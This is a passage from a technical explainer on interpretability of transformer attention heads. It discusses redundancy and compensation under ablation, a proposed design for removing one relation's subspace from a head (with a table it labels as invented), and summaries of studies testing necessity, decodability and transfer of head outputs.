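When several heads do the same thing, disabling one may have little effect even if each contributes a lot. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and each of two heads adds 3 to the score of the correct one. The total advantage of 6 gives the correct word a probability of 99.8%. Disabling either head alone lowers this by about 4.5 percentage points, to 95.3%, while disabling both lowers it by nearly 50 points, to 50%.

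In this example, neither head changes its behavior when the other is ablated. Real models can also compensate actively, because ablating a head changes the residual stream that later heads read, which may change where they attend. Kamath and colleagues suspected this when they had to intervene on so many heads to change the "Aunt Sally" answer.

Such overlap may be a normal result of training. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, start from the observation that many heads remain redundant while others specialise in stages. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that a language model can also have several structurally different circuits for one task, each of them small and sufficient. Finding one circuit therefore doesn't rule out another that does the same job.

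Researchers can limit compensation by freezing the attention patterns of the other heads, or by measuring only a head's direct effect on the prediction. However, heads with frozen patterns can still copy different information, and the direct effect leaves out everything that passes through later layers. Disabling heads in groups would reveal redundancy directly, but GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads alone. A more practical approach is to test every combination within a small set of heads suspected to be redundant, since five heads have only 31 combinations.

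Ablating a whole head removes every relation it encodes, so it can't separate their effects. Testing the head on two tasks, as with head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small, or at one position at a time, as with head 1.4 of the four-layer model, only partly solves this problem. These tests show that the head matters in two situations, but not whether it uses different relations in each.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the most important components for pairs of tasks, which gives some evidence on how often important heads serve several tasks. With one method of ranking components, the two tasks shared between 11% and 31% of the combined set. In circuits made of the top 10% of components, most of the shared components were MLP layers, while attention heads were mainly specific to one task. This suggests that disabling a head damages other tasks less than disabling an MLP layer does. However,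 the comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is a much larger unit than a head, and a head's second role may lie outside the tasks tested.

### Removing one relation at a time

A better test removes the subspace of one relation from a head and measures the effect on two tasks that depend on different relations. For a head that may encode both the object relation and similarity in meaning, the design could be as follows.

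1. Find a query subspace for each relation with balanced contrasts, and measure how much the two subspaces overlap.
2. Write new prompts for two tasks. In one, the model needs to know which noun is the object, and similarity doesn't help. In the other, it needs similarity, and grammar doesn't help.
3. Remove one relation by replacing the query $q$ with $q - P(q - \bar q)$, where $P$ is the projection onto the relation's subspace and $\bar q$ is the head's average query. The average keeps the query closer to what the model normally encounters than setting that part to zero would.
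4. Measure both tasks. Repeat with the other relation, with a random subspace of the same size, and with the whole head disabled.
5. Repeat the main tests with the attention patterns of all other heads frozen.

The accuracies in the next table are invented.

| Change to the head | Object task | Similarity task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% |
| Object subspace removed | 72% | 87% |
| Similarity subspace removed | 89% | 70% |
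| Random subspace removed | 89% | 88% |
| Whole head disabled | 70% | 67% |
| Object subspace removed, other heads frozen | 58% | 87% |

Disabling the whole head lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 20 points, which would also happen if both tasks relied on a single general relation. The subspace rows rule this out because each removal affects only one task. In the last row, accuracy on the object task falls by another 14 points, so other heads had made up for part of the loss by changing where they attend.

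If removing the object subspace had also damaged the similarity task, the overlap from step 1 would help explain why. Suppose the two relations have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for both queries and keys. Removing the first direction from a query of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), so its score with a key of (0.6, 0.8) drops from 1 to 0.64. This overlap makes some damage to the second relation unavoidable, even if the two relations are distinct in the model.

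Removing a term also shifts attention to other words through the softmax. In the first worked example, removing the object term lowers the attention to "fox" from 0.67 to 0.21 and raises the attention to "hunted" from 0.24 to 0.58. Worse performance could come from losing "fox" or from gaining too much of "hunted". To separate these effects, a researcher could keep the other words' weights at their original values and move the attention taken from "fox" to the first token. This works best for heads that write almost nothing when they attend to that token.

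If several heads share the relation, the researcher has to remove it from all of them at once. Each head has its own query space, so each needs its own contrast. If a head has no suitable contrast, the researcher could try removing individual singular directions instead. Ahmad and colleagues report that different directions in one head carry different functions, but that these functions overlap, so the same checks would be necessary.

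### Necessity, readable information and transfer

Even a clean result in this design would show only that the model needs the subspace for one task and not for the other. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tested how far such evidence supports claims about a head's role. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It separates four questions.

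- **Necessity:** Does disabling the head damage the task?
- **Decodability:** Can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's output?
- **Repair:** After ablation, does restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undo the damage?
- **Transfer:** Does moving the head's output to a different prompt make the model carry out the computation from the first prompt?

Most of the selected heads looked convincing by the usual standards. In 13 of 18 model-task combinations (including a control task on facts), disabling up to five heads reduced performance on that task much more than on the others. Classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

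On clock-time tasks in Qwen, disabling the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke also copied that head's output from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, which seems to show that the head carries "addition".

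A control experiment contradicts this. When Quirke took the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, the log-probability rose by 1.34. The head had therefore transferred something general about the prompt rather than the operation. None of the tested heads transferred a computation cleanly.

In another case, a narrow set of tasks made a Qwen head seem specialised. Disabling it appeared to damage arithmetic in particular, but broader tests of the generated text showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic. The head mainly seemed to help produce the answer.

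Despite the failed transfers, some heads may still carry a reusable computation. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. As a check on the method, adding a known task vector to the residual stream raised success on an underspecified comparison prompt from 27% to 80%. But the same vector could not override a prompt containing an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the tests on attention heads required this kind of override.

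Transfer did work for the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, but they moved the queries of 79 heads together, while Quirke moved the outputs of at most five. If a computation is spread over dozens of heads, moving a few of them may fail even though each carries part of it. Quirke notes that the study did not test larger groups of heads.
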